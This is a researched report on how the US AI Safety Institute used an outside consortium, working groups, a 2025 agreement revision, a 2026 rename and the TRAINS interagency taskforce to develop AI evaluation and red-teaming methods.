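The institute had too few people to test frontier models alone, so it relied on outsiders. Companies, universities and civil society groups joined a consortium to help develop guidance and measurement methods. Other federal agencies offered specialist knowledge and laboratories through the TRAINS taskforce, and developers gave access to their models under separate agreements.

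### How an organisation joined the consortium

NIST opened the consortium to applicants on 2 November 2023, the day after Harris and Raimondo announced the institute. It published the call for members, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Applicants first sent a letter of interest describing their intended role, the expertise they would bring, and the products, data or other technical resources they would use. NIST told them to leave out proprietary information because it would not protect anything in the letters.

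NIST would then select from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. This rule makes it hard to favour a particular company but does nothing to balance AI developers with their critics.

Each chosen organisation had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract under which a federal laboratory works with outside partners. If the law barred an organisation from signing one, NIST could offer it a different agreement. Members also paid $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat. The fee added little to the institute's budget, since even 280 paying members would have brought in only $280,000 a year.

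Members mainly contributed in kind. NIST wanted expertise in at least one of 17 fields, including red-teaming, AI fairness, economics and psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities and traits). It also wanted models and data, infrastructure for joint projects, and space for visiting researchers and meetings. The law on CRADAs lets a federal laboratory share staff, equipment and facilities with outside partners but not pay them. Joining the consortium therefore did not bring the kind of award that the House Science Committee questioned that December in RAND's case.

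The notice cites three sections of title 15 of the US Code as its authority. Section 3710a permits CRADAs, section 278h-1 covers NIST's work on AI standards, and section 272 sets out the agency's general functions. The consortium therefore did not depend on Biden's order for its legal basis, and it outlasted the order.

NIST gave the consortium nine tasks. Six of them closely followed what Biden had asked the agency to do, from benchmarks for harmful capabilities to tools for authenticating digital content. The other three concerned the skills of AI workers, how people understand and use AI, and how the organisations that build and use a system depend on one another.

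### Who joined

NIST received over 600 letters by 15 January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). Raimondo launched the consortium on 8 February with more than 200 members, and it had more than 280 by June and more than 290 by December. If each letter came from a different organisation, about a third of the applicants were members at the launch and just under half by the end of the year. NIST did not say how many of the rest it had rejected and how many had dropped out, for example because they would not accept the agreement.

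NIST's current list of consortium members includes most of the leading American AI developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It also includes organisations that study or test those companies' models, such as METR, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety. Black in AI, Queer in AI and the National Fair Housing Alliance bring concerns about discrimination, while JPMorgan Chase, the tractor maker Deere and the New York Public Library are members mainly as users of AI.

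Jacob Taylor, a senior adviser at NIST, said in the agency's call for members that the institute should be "highly interactive" because the technology was changing quickly. His slides for the November 2023 workshop, which NIST published, listed the consortium as one of the institute's three pillars, alongside research and implementation. He described NIST's earlier consortia as partnerships on "pre-competitive" problems, which rival companies can work on together because solving them gives none of them an advantage. A shared method for measuring a model's abilities fits that description better than a decision on whether a particular model is safe to release.

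### What the working groups produced

Soon after the consortium launched, the law firm Mintz noted in *Commerce Department Launches Cross-Sector Consortium on AI Safety* that NIST had not yet announced any concrete projects for it.

By June 2024 there were five working groups: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content (text, images, sound and video made by AI), capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. In *AI Innovation Lab*, a set of slides for NIST's outside advisory committee, Tabassi (2024) tied all five to the executive order. She presented the slides as NIST's chief AI adviser, which suggests that she had already left her post as the institute's chief technology officer.

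The groups probably had little influence on the first drafts of NIST's guidance. NIST released drafts on generative AI, secure software and synthetic content in April 2024, less than three months after the consortium's launch. It had already collected public comments from December to February, and a separate public working group on generative AI had existed since June 2023. Members could still have influenced the final versions, but NIST's timeline does not distinguish their suggestions from the public's.

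The clearest account of the groups' own work comes from their first meeting in person, at the University of Maryland in December 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, members presented three pieces of work:

- **Reporting:** a voluntary template that organisations could use to share how they manage the risks of generative AI, based on guidance NIST had already issued.
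- **Chemical and biological misuse:** ways to improve tests of whether a model could help someone cause harm, including how to assess its capabilities and which threats to consider.
- **Safeguards:** the difficulties of preventing deliberate misuse of models that companies offer as an online service.

These subjects were useful, but NIST's summary lists them with almost none of the findings. Readers cannot tell from it which tests members recommended or whether they disagreed.

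In May 2026 FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. This is slightly overstated, since NIST had published the nine tasks and the summary of the December meeting. But NIST had promised in 2023 that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", and one brief summary of a year's work by more than 290 organisations falls well short of that.

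### Companies and the guidance that applies to them

An AI developer benefits from tests that are cheap to run and that its own models pass. It can get such tests without falsifying anything, by arguing for measuring one risk and leaving out another, or for a threshold that its next model will stay below. This mattered in 2024 because a company that helped write NIST's red-teaming guidance could also influence what it would later have to report under Biden's order.

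The practical case for including companies anyway is that developers know how their models behave and hold data that outsiders lack. NIST also cannot force anyone to follow its guidance, and the government would not have learned much about developers' models from a rigorous test that none of them used. In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing*, the agency's speaker argued that an open process increases "buy-in so that it is widely implemented".

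NIST issued the guidance itself and put drafts out for public comment, so a critic who was not a member could still object to a weak test. This protected against undue influence better than anything in the agreement did. The variety of members also helped in theory, but the working groups needed people's time, and a large company can spare several specialists more easily than a small charity can spare one.

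The agreement's published terms protect NIST's reputation more than the independence of its guidance. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* explains the version sent to members in 2026. Each organisation must name everyone who takes part, even briefly, which makes it possible to trace who worked on what. The agreement also gives members a fixed public statement, which includes that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product, so a company cannot advertise its membership as proof that its AI is safe.

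The same terms restrict members who want to criticize the consortium. Members may share NIST's own announcements, but otherwise they may use only the fixed statement when discussing the consortium, and they must send articles such as opinion pieces to NIST for clearance. A member civil society group that thought companies had weakened a benchmark would need NIST's permission to say so in a newspaper. Neither the 2023 notice nor the 2026 FAQ mentions a conflict-of-interest rule or a limit on developers' share of a working group. Publishing the groups' drafts and members' comments on them would be a stronger safeguard than anything in the published terms.

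### The revised agreement of 2025

In early March 2025 NIST sent members a new version of the agreement. Smith (2025), drawing on a report by Wired, wrote that NIST was now telling partners to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". She added that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and that in the earlier agreement it had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in models' outputs. The new wording resembled that of Executive Order 14179, which Trump had signed that January.

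The trade news site Biometric Update described a broader change, saying NIST told its partners to remove all references to those three terms from their objectives. Such an order would limit what members could work on, whereas dropping a term from a list of skills changes what NIST asks for.

NIST's own lists support the narrower account. The 2023 notice includes "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", but none of these is among the 11 skills on the application page that NIST updated in October 2026. The page also leaves out trustworthy AI, red-teaming, teamwork between people and AI, and methods that study technology in its social setting. The only new field is security vulnerabilities. The lists confirm that NIST removed the terms, but not that it did so in March 2025.

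A word's removal from the list also doesn't reliably show that the work has stopped. Red-teaming is no longer listed, yet in March 2026 NIST described an automated red-teaming system that CAISI had built. The removal of "fairness" probably matters more, because it fits the wider retreat from work on discrimination after the change to CAISI. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported in April that Trump's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners, which raised questions about political influence on how they evaluate AI.

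### A new name and six task groups

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the body the NIST AI Consortium and called for new members. NIST had expected to reopen applications in 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended using the consortium. The formal notice, NIST (2026), cites that plan, Executive Order 14179 and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The consortium's new aims include wider adoption of AI, AI-assisted science and the use of American AI products.

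| Task group | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation "zero drafts" | Early drafts of standards for checking whether a system meets its design and suits its purpose, which private standards bodies would then develop |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts, for a NIST research programme called ARIA |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | A list of the main gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation |
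| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Work with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on models |
| Documentation cards | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Shared methods for evaluating AI in these fields |

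Much of this continues earlier work under different names. NIST restarted the old consortium's chemical and biological group, which deals with one of the dangers that most worried the institute's founders, but synthetic content no longer has its own group. BENGAL will study misinformation, even though the Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework. But its goal is to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, which is very different from the institute's early concern with discrimination against the public.

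Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment to their agreements. NIST expected work to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which implies it had slowed or stopped, though the agency did not say when. NIST had reported at least 290 member organisations in March, but the consortium's member list had about 190 entries in October. Some members may have left or not yet signed the amendment.

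The application page now invites help with "a measurement science for super intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term, so the wording does not reflect a new scientific programme. Under its new terms, NIST will give members the full list of the consortium's activities, goals and outcomes, and outsiders may therefore not learn much more than before.

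### Why the institute needed other agencies

Kelly told NIST's advisory committee in June 2024 that the institute's tests would focus first on capabilities that could threaten national security. The consortium was poorly suited to discussing subjects such as how to build a weapon, because it had hundreds of members and most of them were not cleared to see classified information.

To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear device, testers need questions about the steps that are hard to work out from public sources, and they need to know the right answers. Otherwise they could mistake a confident but useless reply for a dangerous one, or miss a real danger. Much of the relevant information is classified, so the people who write the questions and mark the answers need clearances and secure computers. In biology, testers may also need a laboratory to find out whether a model's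 instructions work.

Building all this inside NIST would have taken years and far more than the institute's $10 million. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, an interview with the Washington think tank CSIS, Kelly said the work had to bring in agencies across the government "for their expertise".

The Energy Department was an obvious partner because some of its national laboratories design and maintain American nuclear weapons. Its officials signed a memorandum with Commerce in July and August 2024 that provided for visits, exchanges of information and planning for possible joint research (Department of Energy, 2024). Laboratory staff would take part at the direction of the Energy Department or its nuclear security agency, so the institute could ask for their help but not assign them work.

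### The TRAINS taskforce

On 20 November 2024 the institute extended this approach to several departments by forming the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The institute chaired it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code security
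- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency

The taskforce was to cover nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members would work together to develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess risks and carry out red-teaming exercises. NIST said the taskforce put into practice the "whole-of-government approach" that Biden had directed in his October national security memorandum on AI. NIST did not say in the announcement whether the memorandum called for this taskforce or left the institute to decide how agencies should cooperate.

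The laboratories also offered expertise outside weapons. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's two representatives were Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Baweja said the taskforce would let specialists evaluate models before release. Psychology is relevant because a model's danger depends partly on what a person can do with its answers.

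The institute's right to see unreleased models came from its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, not from the consortium or the taskforce. The agreements also covered models after their public release. NIST announced that under them the institute planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies. By March 2026 CAISI had agreements with three frontier developers, which also let its testers ignore the usual terms of service when they tried to break through a model's safeguards.

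### Results and growth

The taskforce was two months old when Trump took office. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* had reported that the institute's future was in doubt because Trump intended to repeal Biden's order. But the taskforce dealt with national security, which remained a priority of the new administration, and CAISI took over as chair.

NIST's March 2026 slides listed the same departments and agencies as at the founding. By May, NIST was reporting participants from more than 10 agencies, without naming any new ones. The taskforce may have grown that spring, or NIST may have started counting agencies within the same department separately.

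NIST has published very little about what the taskforce found. In its announcement and its March 2026 slides, it names no model that the taskforce tested and gives no results. The slides mention published reports on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but credit those reports to CAISI. One of the taskforce's stated goals is to pass findings to national security agencies for use in their work.

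Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed report on how a model helped with a biological weapon could help an attacker, and the companies' agreements provide for results to be exchanged confidentially. But NIST could publish the number of models tested, the general methods and the kinds of changes developers made afterwards without revealing much dangerous information. Outside scientists could then judge the tests.
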